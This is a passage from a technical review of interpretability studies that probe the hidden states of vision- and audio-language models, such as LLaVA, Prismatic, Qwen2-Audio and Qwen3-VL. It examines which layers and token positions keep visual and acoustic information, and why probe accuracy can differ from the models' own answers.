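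Suppose, for example, that one number in the patch vectors is +3 in half of the patches and −3 in the other half for a picture of a banana, and +1 and −1 for a picture of a lime. Both averages are zero, so a probe on the averaged vector can't tell the two apart. If the adapter replaces every negative number with zero, the averages become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe can separate them. The adapter adds no information, because the individual patch vectors already differed. An adapter with attention can also give more weight to the patches that contain the object, which a plain average cannot do.

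The loss probably looks worse than it is because the object probe had at most four training pictures for each of its 708 classes. The colour probe had far more for each of its ten labels, so the object probe, like a probe for hundreds of speakers, will fail first if the differences between classes shrink.

There is no sign that the language model's knowledge made an object's usual colour easier to read. In all three models, the decoder's best colour score was slightly below that of the original encoder. This knowledge could have been another reason for colour to become more readable, because a language model is trained on many texts that describe bananas as yellow, and its weights could turn "banana" into "yellow" at the image positions. That would not violate the data processing inequality, since knowing the object already settles its usual colour.

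### Category, count, size and spread

Billa probed three vision-language models on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. One was LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder. The other two were Prismatic models with the same adapter design, language model and training recipe, but different encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Of these two encoders, only SigLIP was trained with captions, so comparing the two models is the closest thing in the probing literature to a controlled test of how that training affects the later layers.

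The attributes were the object category (69 labels), a broader category (12 labels), the number of objects, their average size and how widely they were spread across the picture. The last column below, which is not in the paper, combines the standard deviations that Billa reports for the adapter and the last layer over five random splits. It is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Attribute | Model | Encoder | Adapter | Layer 16 | Last layer | Change after adapter | Combined SD |
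|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | LLaVA | .784 | .770 | .793 | .808 | +.038 | .014 |
| | Prismatic, DINOv2 | .795 | .792 | .794 | .792 | .000 | .019 |
| | Prismatic, SigLIP | .813 | .804 | .811 | .819 | +.015 | .018 |
| Broad category | LLaVA | .802 | .797 | .833 | .842 | +.045 | .014 |
| | Prismatic, DINOv2 | .837 | .832 | .834 | .839 | +.007 | .017 |
| | Prismatic, SigLIP | .837 | .832 | .849 | .851 | +.019 | .020 |
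| Object count | Prismatic, DINOv2 | .581 | .594 | .611 | .614 | +.020 | .022 |
| | Prismatic, SigLIP | .594 | .598 | .652 | .647 | +.049 | .019 |
| Object size | Prismatic, DINOv2 | .667 | .679 | .693 | .688 | +.009 | .012 |
| | Prismatic, SigLIP | .654 | .669 | .722 | .699 | +.030 | .024 |
| Spatial spread | Prismatic, DINOv2 | .470 | .465 | .475 | .487 | +.022 | .026 |
| | Prismatic, SigLIP | .478 | .459 | .507 | .481 | +.022 | .027 |

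No attribute became harder to decode between the adapter and the last layer. Only three of the twelve changes, those in the two category scores in LLaVA and the object count with SigLIP, are more than twice the combined standard deviation. This test is probably too strict, because the probes at different layers seem to have used the same splits, and a hard split lowers the scores at both layers. The standard deviation of the paired differences would be a better measure, but the paper does not report it.

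Billa concludes from the Prismatic pair that a decoder amplifies visual information when the encoder learned from captions and does not amplify it otherwise. The strongest evidence is the probe score for object count, which rose by .049 with SigLIP and .020 with DINOv2. The difference between these gains is .029, about the same as its combined standard deviation. The difference is even smaller for object category. These results favour the conclusion but are too noisy to establish it.

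The absolute scores also require care. COCO's categories are very uneven, with people in about half of its pictures, so always naming the most common category would probably score much higher than the 1.4 per cent expected from random guessing. For count, size and spread, Billa also trained probes on a language model that read only the captions, and these scored between .415 and .495. With pictures, the scores for spread range from .459 to .507, so the pictures may add little information about spread beyond what is in the captions.

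### A thousand categories, and breeds of dog

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, tested linear probes on a harder task, sorting images into the thousand ImageNet categories. They averaged the hidden states of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, over the image positions and trained a linear classifier on the average at each of several decoder layers. The classifiers did about as well as those trained on the output of self-supervised vision encoders. A decoder trained mainly on text can therefore represent a thousand visual categories in a linearly readable form.

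They also tested whether these directions affect the model's descriptions. They subtracted the average state for one category from the average for another and added the result at every image position. When they shifted the states for a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The intervention worked best in the early to middle layers. Directions taken from the category words worked no better than random ones, so the decoder seems to represent a pictured pizza differently from the word "pizza".

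In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) appear to have found a limit to this stability. They trained linear probes on the encoder, the adapter and the decoder's output to identify everyday objects, dog breeds, bird species, the number of objects (one to four) and the relative position of two objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of their models, both with 7 billion parameters.

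| Task | Chance | Model | Encoder | Adapter | Decoder output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 6.6 | LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 |
| | | LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | LLaVA-1.5 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 |
| | | LLaVA-NeXT | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 |
| Bird species | 6.6 | LLaVA-1.5 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 |
| | | LLaVA-NeXT | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 |
| Count | 25 | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
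| | | LLaVA-NeXT | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| Relative position | 25 | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| | | LLaVA-NeXT | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 |

Probe accuracy falls by a few points for everyday objects on the way to the output, but by more than half for breeds and species. A larger decoder helps only partly. In the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, the output probe for dog breeds reached 51.3 per cent. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training that joins the adapter to the decoder, and point out that only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds.

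However, the last column isn't comparable with the decoder scores of Billa or Rajaram and colleagues, because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the decoder's states over the tokens of its reply rather than the image positions. If the model sees a terrier and writes "poodle", those states will mostly reflect the word "poodle". In LLaVA-NeXT, the probe and the model's own answers were equally accurate on everyday objects (94.1 per cent), count (81.2) and position (37.6), which suggests that the probe was largely picking up the answer. The results therefore show that information about the breed often fails to reach the reply, but not that it fades from the image positions.

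Other results suggest that fine distinctions survive there. Many of the 708 classes used by Chen and colleagues have specialised or scientific names, and probes on the image positions identified 57 to 70 per cent of the objects after training on at most four pictures of each. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence for this because about 120 of its categories are dog breeds, and a probe could get all of them wrong and still be right on almost nine-tenths of a balanced test set. Measuring accuracy on the dog breeds alone, at the image positions in each layer, would settle whether fine distinctions survive.

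### Where things are

The position task has the opposite pattern in LLaVA-1.5. A probe on the encoder correctly identified whether one object was above, below, left or right of another about half the time, and the output probe did better. In the 13-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 50.5 per cent at the encoder to 72.6 per cent at the output. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that CLIP loses the arrangement of objects and that the decoder partly makes up for this.

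A decoder can't recover an arrangement that the encoder has lost, though. The question alone doesn't reveal the answer either, since the language model scored 25.6 per cent on this task without a picture, close to chance. The patch vectors must therefore have contained the information. The encoder probe probably failed to detect it because mean pooling can lose the arrangement of patches, just as it can lose the order of sounds.

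A pooled probe for object categories depends little on layout. Cutting COCO pictures into 16 tiles and shuffling the tiles lowered the accuracy of the object probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder only from 76.9 to 72.5 per cent. Flat category accuracy across the decoder's layers is therefore weak evidence that the decoder preserves a picture's layout.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, avoided pooling by testing each image position separately in LLaVA-OneVision, a model with a SigLIP encoder. They examined the value vectors, which attention copies from one position to another. The segmentation tasks tested whether these vectors showed which patches belonged to an object. The correspondence tasks tested whether they could be used to match corresponding points in two pictures, such as the left ears of two different cats, or to follow an object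 through a video. One task used a trained linear classifier, and the others compared the vectors directly.

Segmentation scores improved up to layers 14 and 15 and then dropped steeply. Correspondence scores improved around layers 7 to 10 and then declined steadily. The curves for object category were flat, and this difference suggests that what is in the picture remains more readable than where it is in the decoder's later layers. The evidence is indirect because each value vector contains only the part of the hidden state that one group of attention heads uses, so information can leave the value vectors and remain elsewhere in the state.

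The same study supports the finding that further training can make an encoder's output less readable. The original SigLIP beat the output of LLaVA-OneVision's adapter on all six tasks. It also beat the decoder's best value vector on three of them, even though choosing the best of all heads and layers favours the decoder. On matching points between pictures, however, the decoder's best score was 46.1, against 41.6 for the original SigLIP and 36.9 for the adapter's output. Because LLaVA-OneVision's scores were measured after the adapter, they don't separate the effect of retraining the encoder from that of the adapter.

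### How a decoder can repair weak visual vectors

The decoder can also do some of the encoder's work. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, because a patch of fur is hard to identify without the rest of the animal. The study used 567 pictures with 2,840 marked regions.

Their method was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state in the middle of the decoder and ranks every token in the vocabulary. It requires no trained classifier. The score for a part depends on the rank $r$ of its name among the $|V|$ tokens:

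$$s = 1 - \frac{\log r}{\log |V|}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place. Takishita and colleagues took the best score among all the patches in a region, so a part counts as identifiable even if only one patch is enough to identify it. The unaltered models' average scores were about 0.8 or higher.

The researchers then blocked attention between the patches of the part and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the decoder made little difference to the scores, so the patches normally get most of their context from the rest of the picture in CLIP. Blocking it in both CLIP and the decoder lowered the scores sharply. When they blocked it only in CLIP, though, the scores recovered most of the way to normal in the decoder of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

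This is possible because the intervention left the rest of the picture intact, including the vectors for the cat's body, and the decoder's attention could bring that context to the ear. The repair worked even though each patch in the decoder can attend only to earlier patches.

When the researchers blocked attention only in CLIP's last six layers, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered completely, but models with smaller decoders did not. With more layers blocked, the recovery came later and was less complete. Blocking all 24 layers had almost the same effect as blocking the last 18. The decoder apparently can't replace the processing that CLIP does in its early layers.

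### Lighting, symmetry and other judgements of beauty

In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) probed for aesthetic ratings rather than objects. People had rated the photographs for overall quality and for eleven attributes, such as lighting and symmetry. Ryu and Yanaka trained a penalised linear regression to predict each rating from the activations of three versions of Qwen3-VL and two of Gemma 3, both recent open models. They used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, for comparison.

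The table gives the rank correlation (1 would mean a perfect ordering) between predicted and actual ratings at the best layer. The Qwen3-VL column is for the 2-billion-parameter version. Its probes read the decoder's text positions, which follow the picture and contain a request to assess its aesthetics.

| Attribute | Qwen3-VL | DINOv3, large |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | .725 | .666 |
| Lighting | .509 | .436 |
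| Rule of thirds | .288 | .230 |
| Emphasis on an object | .722 | .696 |
| Symmetry | .315 | .313 |
| Vivid colour | .686 | .685 |

More attributes were easier to read from this Qwen3-VL model's decoder than from its encoder, and none became much harder. Ryu and Yanaka also report that DINOv3 has the lowest correlations on nearly every attribute, and infer that the language decoder contributes aesthetic information that a vision-only model lacks. But a DINOv3 model beats at least one of the vision-language models on five of the eleven attributes, including symmetry, repetition and vivid colour. The vision-language models' advantage is clearest for overall quality, lighting and interesting content, which people often talk about.

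A second experiment gives some support to the idea that written descriptions matter. Ryu and Yanaka used 100 ratings from each person as training data to predict how that person would rate a picture. For photographs, the text positions gave better predictions than the image positions or the encoder. For artworks this advantage disappeared, and in Qwen3-VL the image positions did better. Ryu and Yanaka suggest that the models' training data contains many comments on the quality of photographs but few on the quality of artworks. They used only one dataset of photographs and one of artworks, so other differences between the datasets could also explain the result.

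### Do pictures survive better than voices?

The usual contrast is between object category, which stays readable, and speaker identity, which does not. Besides belonging to different senses, these attributes differ in how often text mentions them. Captions often name objects, but a transcript or a description of a recording rarely identifies an unknown speaker. In Billa's probes of Qwen2-Audio, emotion and everyday sounds, which a description would mention, also stayed readable.

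The hidden states at the image positions also suggest that the decoder shifts image information towards content that words can name. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied the logit lens to these states and found that in later layers they match words for the object in that part of the picture. On average, the match was best at layer 25.7 of 33. Segmentation, which depends on exact outlines that captions don't give, gets worse in the later layers of LLaVA-OneVision.

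Some evidence goes against this explanation. Captions often omit the number and size of objects in a picture, yet neither attribute faded in the Prismatic models. Takishita and colleagues found no clear relation between how often the names of body parts occur in LLaVA's training data and how well the model identifies those parts. However, this tests the effect of how often captions name something, not whether they can name it at all. Even "hoof" is common enough for a language model to have learned it from ordinary text.

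Billa concedes that texture, depth or material would probably show stronger losses than the attributes in the table. Telling apart individual people, or two dogs of the same breed, would be a closer visual counterpart to identifying a speaker. The counterpart to pitch in hertz would be the exact shade of a surface, but Chen and colleagues probed visible colour only as one of ten names, and only in separate encoders. None of these studies followed individual identity or exact shade through a decoder. The flat curves therefore show that decoders preserve nameable visual categories well, but they do not show that decoders preserve pictures better than voices.

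## Which token positions hold the information

Probes did poorly at identifying dog breeds from the hidden states of a model's reply, but other probes could distinguish hundreds of kinds of object using the states at the image positions. Both results can be right because the probes read different positions in the decoder. An accuracy for "layer 20" therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which positions the probe read. The usual choices are the audio or image positions, the positions of the question, the last position, or an average of them all.

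### What a state can depend on

With causal attention, the state at position $t$ in layer $l$ depends only on the states at positions 1 to $t$ in the layer below:

$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\right)$$

At any layer of the decoder, a state can depend only on the decoder's input at its own position and earlier ones. If the input is a fixed instruction, then a picture, then a question, the states at the instruction's positions therefore hold no information about the picture. This limit does not apply inside a vision encoder that processes the whole picture at once, so the vector for an early patch may already reflect later patches when it enters the decoder.

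| Position | What its states can depend on |
|---|---|
| Instruction | the instruction alone, so they are the same for every picture |
| Picture | the instruction and, through the encoder, the whole picture |
| Question | the instruction, the whole picture and the question up to that word |
| Last position | the whole input |

The order of the picture and the question matters when a probe's label depends on the question. If a picture has a black background, the answer to "Is the background black?" is yes, and the answer to "Is the background white?" is no. When the picture comes first, the image positions have exactly the same states in both cases, so no probe on them can get both answers right.

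Putting the question first removes this limit. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti et al., 2026) measured the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing the image states with those computed for the picture alone. With the question after the picture, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. The small difference came from a system prompt in front of the picture. With the question first, the similarity fell to 0.86 on average and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, putting it first changed the words that the logit lens matched to some patches from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase".

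A prompt placed before a recording can change the audio states in the same way. An emotion probe may give a different curve after a question about emotion than after a request for a transcript. Rahul and colleagues avoided this complication by giving Gemma 4 no prompt.

The altered image states did not lead to better answers. On NaturalBench, a test with groups of related questions and pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1 per cent of the groups entirely right with the question last and 27.0 per cent with the question first. Abhinandan and colleagues then blocked the last position from attending to the picture at every layer. Accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items fell by 9.6 percentage points with the question first but did not change with the question last, apparently because the question positions already held the information needed to answer. But accuracy was only 58.8 per cent before the block, so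 this test could have missed a small effect.

*What's in the Image* (2024) also found that the question positions matter. The model still scored 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers stopped only the generated tokens from attending to the picture, but it failed completely when they stopped the question positions from doing so.

### Four probes on pictures of documents

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained separate linear probes at each layer of three vision-language models on the average of the image positions, the average of the question positions, the average of all positions, and the last position alone. The image always came before the question. The four tasks had yes-or-no answers, with chance at 50 per cent, and most had 100,000 training examples.

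The probe on the image positions had an accuracy close to 50 per cent for most tasks and models. The probe on the last position usually did best. The table gives the last-position probe's accuracy at the best layer of Qwen2.5-VL 32B, next to the accuracy of the model's own answers, in per cent.

| Task | Example question | Last-position probe | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Is the background black? | 92.8 | 68.0 |
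| Reading a word | Is the text "Spencerlan"? | 79.8 | 54.4 |
| Page structure | Is the red boxed region a title? | 92.9 | 66.5 |
| Charts | Is Pale Green the minimum? | 70.5 | 63.3 |

Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that the image positions hold less of the information needed for the answer. They mention mean pooling and the order of picture and question as possible reasons, but the order alone could produce this result. Their labels depend on the question as well as the picture, so a probe limited to the image positions would score near chance even if those positions held a perfect description of the page.

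Probes at the question positions were often the most accurate in the early layers, but their accuracy declined near the end. Some of the early accuracy may come from the question text rather than the picture. In the word task, the false candidates are misreadings by a smaller model, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian", so a probe could do well by detecting strings that aren't words. Training a probe on the questions without the pictures would measure this shortcut.

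At the last position, accuracy was low in the early layers and then rose in sharp steps. Within each model, the steps came at about the same layers for every task. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B, they came near layers 12 and 43 of 64. Accuracy often peaked before the final layer.

The gap between the two columns of scores is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only examples that Qwen2.5-VL 3B got wrong and discarded the other 78 per cent. This selection probably lowers the score of the larger model from the same family, and it may also raise the probe's score. If the smaller model answered the same yes-or-no questions, the correct label is always the opposite of its answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting a bias that the two models share and reversing it.

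### Nodes and arrows in a diagram

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested the image positions more fairly. They asked the same question about every picture, so the label depended on the picture alone, and they probed each patch separately instead of averaging them. The pictures were diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. They probed for eleven properties, including the colour of node A, the direction of the arrow between A and B, and the number of arrows.

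The encoder and the decoder's image and text parts had separate probes, mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B. All patches shared one probe per layer in the encoder and the image part, while each word position in the text part had its own probe.

The first probes for node colour had perfect accuracy on some patches because they detected whatever colour the patch contained, whether or not it belonged to node A. Yoshida and colleagues therefore added an equal number of training diagrams without node A, labelled "absent".

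After this correction, probes could read the colour and shape of node A mainly from the patches around it. They could read the counts from almost every patch in the later encoder layers, including blank background. Properties of the arrows were harder to read from any single patch. These scores changed little at the adapter or across the decoder's image positions. Among the text positions, accuracy for most properties rose sharply at the words that name the target, such as "node A", which suggests that the decoder collects the relevant facts from the image at those words.

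The evidence is weakest for the properties that the model gets wrong. Each layer's score is the accuracy at its best patch. With two labels and 200 diagrams per layout, the accuracy of a probe at chance has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the best of many patches can exceed 50 per cent by luck. For paths from A to B through a third node, even the probes at text positions were only slightly above chance.

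### The last layer's unread states

The model computes the probabilities for the next token from a single state:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U\, h_T^{(L)}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $T$ is the last position and $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary. The state $h_T^{(L)}$ depends on all positions in layer $L-1$ but on no other position in layer $L$, so the last layer's states at the audio or image positions have no effect on the prediction. This is also true for longer replies, because each new token attends to states from the layer below. Yoshida and colleagues therefore left these states out of their interventions.

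Training that scores only text predictions does not reward keeping sound or image information in the last layer's states at audio and image positions. This layer applies the same weights at every position, and training adapts those weights to predicting text. A fall in probe accuracy at the last layer's audio positions is therefore unsurprising and need not make the model's predictions worse. Because retention uses this layer, it can make such a harmless change look like a loss.

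This argument covers only the last layer. In Gemma 4, speaker identification at the audio positions had fallen sharply by halfway through the decoder, when many later layers could still have read those states. In Qwen2-Audio, most of the drop in identifying LibriSpeech speakers came before layer 16. The effect of such an early decline depends on what later positions have already copied, which a probe on the audio positions can't measure.

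Yoshida and colleagues tested how long the image positions matter. At the patches where a probe beat chance, they replaced the states with an average state and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with replacing the same number of random patches.

| Property | Chance (%) | Model's answers (%) | Layer 0 | Layer 18 | Layer 35 |
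|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of node A | 20.0 | 78.4 | −52.0 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
| Arrows into node A | 20.0 | 53.7 | −19.7 | −3.9 | 0.0 |
| Colour of arrow A–B | 12.5 | 80.6 | −28.8 | −30.7 | 0.0 |
| Solid or dashed arrow | 50.0 | 85.7 | −9.1 | −4.5 | 0.0 |
| Direction of arrow A–B | 50.0 | 53.9 | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

Information about the node's shape seems to have mostly moved out of the image positions by the middle of the decoder, but the model still needed those positions for the arrow's colour. For direction, the model's accuracy was already so close to chance that no replacement could have lowered it much.

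Layer 35 feeds the last of the 36 layers, so the last position could still have received image information from it. Replacing the patches that probes could still read at layer 35 did no more harm than random replacements. Both may have done equal harm, but the simplest explanation is that the answer no longer depended on those patches.

### What reaches the last position

A decline at the last position is more serious, because the model applies its output matrix to that state. In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) probed both kinds of position in four audio-language models. In each clip, one property of the sound, such as volume, pitch or background noise, increases or decreases over time, and the model has to identify the direction. For the audio positions, they averaged the states within each of 16 stretches of the clip and joined the results, which preserves the order that a single average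 loses.

Information about the direction reached the last position at around layer 5. This fits with *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026), which found that text positions already send 16.2 per cent of their attention to audio at layer 2, compared with 3.6 per cent to images. However, attention shares do not show what information moves between positions.

After layer 5, probes for volume, background noise and roughness were still nearly perfect on the last layer's audio states, and they did similarly well at the last token position in layers near the end of the decoder. Information about pitch and speaking speed faded towards the output both in the audio states and at the last token position, so the loss cannot be explained by the final audio states going unused.

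Position also matters within a recording. Ryu and Yanaka probed one of the models, Kimi-Audio, at the last token of each quarter of the clip, and the first and fourth quarters gave better results than the middle two. The decoder state at the end of the first quarter cannot draw on later tokens, but the encoder may already have mixed some of the later sound into the early audio vectors. A probe there may also be using the starting noise level, since if a clip begins with loud noise, the noise probably decreases. Halfway through a gradual change, the level is about the same whether the noise is increasing or decreasing, so this cue disappears. Ryu and Yanaka do not establish the cause.

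### Averaging over all positions

Billa included the text positions in the average, which could dilute the audio signal. The table shows the last-layer results of Billa's check on Ultravox.

| Attribute | All positions | Audio positions only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker (LibriSpeech) | .565 | .544 | −.021 |
| Word (LibriSpeech) | .573 | .559 | −.014 |
| Speaker (CREMA-D) | .140 | .140 | .000 |
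| Emotion (CREMA-D) | .556 | .553 | −.004 |
| Sound class (ESC-50) | .613 | .603 | −.011 |

The largest change is about as big as the variation between random splits. When averaged over all positions, the accuracy for words was .535 in Billa's main experiment and .573 here, so repeating the measurement changed that score more than restricting the average did.

Billa attributes the similarity to the decoder mixing information across positions, so that text positions carry the audio signal by layer 16. This may be true, but the check doesn't establish it. Ultravox received only the audio and a short chat template. Any template tokens before the audio have the same states for every clip, and if the audio tokens greatly outnumber the template tokens after them, the two averages will be nearly identical wherever the signal lies. Probing only the template tokens after the audio would test the explanation.

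This result may not hold for other models. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) found that in Chameleon, a model that can produce both images and text, much of the image information reaches the text through one token that marks the end of the image. When the researchers blocked the text from attending to that token, the smaller version of Chameleon's score on a visual question test fell from 0.51 to 0.25, and its captioning scores fell almost to zero. Averaging over hundreds of image positions could easily hide information held at a single position.

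### Reading states through the output vocabulary

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) compared token positions with the logit lens, also called vocabulary projection. The study tested DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio on 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the animal making a sound. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's gender is". At each layer, the study measured how often the correct label scored highest among the possible labels.

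This procedure is itself a linear classifier, but with fixed weights. For a state $h$, it chooses

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y\in Y}\; w_y\cdot h$$

where $Y$ is the set of labels and $w_y$ is the row of the output matrix for the label's token. A trained probe can choose any weights, including these, so the best linear probe on a layer does at least as well as the projection. A low projection score is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is unreadable. It may only mean that the state does not yet use the directions that the output matrix reads. A high score shows more than a high probe accuracy does, because the information is already in a form that would favour the right word.

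The projection also isn't trained on labels, so it can't learn a shortcut from them, but it can make errors that a trained probe would not. On animal sounds, it scored well below chance at some layers of DeSTA2. A trained probe could turn a consistent error of this kind into correct predictions.

The scores generally rose with depth, with sharp drops and recoveries. They mostly kept rising for recordings that the model labelled correctly, but peaked and then fell for the others. Yang and colleagues interpret the fall as later layers degrading good information. Some of this contrast comes from the method itself. The projection at the last layer is the model's own answer, so the score must end at 100 per cent for correctly labelled recordings and at zero for the rest.

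### Does the answer come straight from the audio?

Yang and colleagues measured the projection at the word that names the attribute ("gender") and at the last word ("is"). In the final layers, the projection was usually higher at the last word. They then blocked the last position from attending to the audio, so that it could draw only on earlier text positions, and accuracy dropped notably in most cases. They conclude that the models mainly query the audio directly when they answer, instead of gathering the attribute earlier in the text.

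The block is stronger evidence for this than the comparison of words, because the state at "gender" has to predict the next word of the sentence, so it may hold the attribute in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. However, in a separate test on Kimi-Audio with the audio first, Ryu and Yanaka also found with trained probes that deeper layers concentrate the information at the end of the question and the last position, not at the attribute word.

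*Direct or Mediated?* reaches a different conclusion for four newer models, including Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-Audio. It blocked attention in windows of five layers and found that transcription worsened most when the generated tokens could not attend to the audio. Question answering worsened more when the prompt could not attend to the audio, or when the generated tokens could not attend to the prompt. For inputs that joined two recordings, probes trained on the average of the prompt positions also recovered spoken commands, music genres and everyday sounds, with best accuracies between 67 and 90 per cent.

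The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. A model predicts the first token of its reply from the last position of the prompt. *Direct or Mediated?* counts that position as part of the prompt, so blocking the generated tokens from attending to the audio cannot affect the first token, which may determine a multiple-choice answer. The direct query that *AudioLens* found at the last position would then count as part of the route through the prompt. A transcript has many tokens, and the model predicts all but the first from generated positions, which could explain why direct access matters so much more for transcription. Blocking the last prompt position separately from the rest of the prompt would test this explanation.

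## When the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong

A probe on a model's hidden states can detect that a speaker is whispering even when the model describes the tone as neutral. The probe-answer gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers about the same attribute, and it roughly measures how often this happens. Published gaps often reach tens of percentage points. Part of the gap comes from how researchers score the answers, or from help that only the probe gets.

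### Tone of voice in three models

Koduru and colleagues played the Expresso recordings to the three audio-language models they had probed. They asked each model what the person was saying and told it to describe the tone briefly, suggesting words such as "whispering" and "laughing". They then used a keyword list to sort the replies into ten tones, plus an eleventh category for everything else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each style and, for comparison, the accuracy of the probe on the last decoder layer.

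| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.2 | 66.6 | 28.6 |
| Enunciated | 46.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |
| Happy | 13.6 | 44.0 | 19.4 |
| Laughing | 17.4 | 85.1 | 51.2 |
| Sad | 3.8 | 30.4 | 1.7 |
| Whispered | 1.2 | 93.9 | 14.8 |
| Confused | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| All styles | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |
| Probe, last layer | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| Gap | 59.0 | 19.9 | 37.0 |

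Koduru and colleagues compare the answers with a chance level of 14.3 per cent, which makes the two weaker models, Qwen2-Audio and Chroma, look better than they are. Their keyword list has no entry for default or enunciated speech, so they presumably counted "neutral" as correct for both. A model that called every clip neutral would then be right for two of the seven styles, or 28.6 per cent, and both models scored lower than that.

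The scoring also marks some reasonable answers as wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad reading as "sleepy", which fits slow, quiet speech. All three models did badly on confused speech, perhaps partly because the list of accepted answers includes "confused", "puzzled" and "bewildered" but not "hesitant" or "questioning". The probe avoids this problem because it can only choose among the seven labels.

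### The leakage ratio

Koduru and colleagues also measured whether the answers depend more on the sentence or on the way the speaker says it. Their leakage ratio is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)}$$

where $\hat t$ is the tone in the model's reply, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the speaking style. NMI, or normalised mutual information, is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. A ratio near 1 means that the answers mostly follow the words, and a ratio near 0 means that they mostly follow the voice.

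| Measure | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI with the sentence | .234 | .140 | .254 |
| NMI with the style | .006 | .374 | .047 |
| Leakage ratio | .977 | .272 | .844 |
| Leakage ratio, seven clusters | .787 | .020 | .318 |
| Sentences given one tone in all styles | 30.5% | 0.6% | 19.9% |

Qwen2-Audio's answers were almost unrelated to the speaking style. Chroma labeled "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker laughed or whispered. But Qwen2.5-Omni's answers changed with the speaking style, even for an ordinary sentence about the weather.

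The first version of the ratio is biased towards the words, because there are many sentences and only a few clips of each. Suppose a model is given two clips of every sentence and answers "happy" or "sad" at random, with equal probability. Half of the sentences will get the same answer twice, so they will seem to determine the answer. The estimated mutual information between sentence and answer is half a bit, although the true value is zero.

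To reduce this bias, Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences by vocabulary into seven clusters, the same number as the styles. The order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma's ratio fell from .844 to .318. Its NMI with style does not depend on the clusters, so the ratios imply an NMI with the clusters of about .022, almost the same as Qwen2-Audio's .021. Chroma's ratio is therefore lower than Qwen2-Audio's because Chroma is more sensitive to style. The paper still classes Chroma as driven by content, although the corrected ratio suggests that it is driven by style. The correction may go too far, since sentences with similar vocabulary can include both cheerful and angry ones.

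The prompt may have added to the leakage. It asked for the words along with the tone, so a reply could repeat the sentence. If the keyword search covered the whole reply, a reply that repeated "Happy reading!" would count as a happy tone whatever the model wrote about the voice. For seven sentences, all the models gave the same tone in every style, and all seven contain explicit emotion words such as "happy".

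### Similar probe scores, different answers

The probe on the last layer predicts style more accurately for Qwen2-Audio than for Qwen2.5-Omni, yet Qwen2-Audio names the tone correctly little more than a third as often. The last layer's audio states cannot affect the answer, so it is better to compare the two models in the middle of the decoder. The probes there score 79.1 and 78.4 per cent, almost the same despite the large difference in the models' answers. Probe accuracy in the decoder therefore does not predict whether a model will use the information.

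Koduru and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Omni answers better because it was trained to generate speech as well as text. They say the comparison holds the architecture fixed, but the two models differ in adapter type, decoder depth, training data and instructions. Any of these differences could have helped Qwen2.5-Omni describe voices.

Chroma is evidence against this explanation. Its developers trained it to clone voices, which requires capturing how a person sounds, but it named the tone only slightly more often than Qwen2-Audio did. Koduru and colleagues reply that this training preserves style for synthesis but not for text. That may be right, but it would mean that training a model to produce speech is not enough to make its written answers reflect how the speaker sounds.

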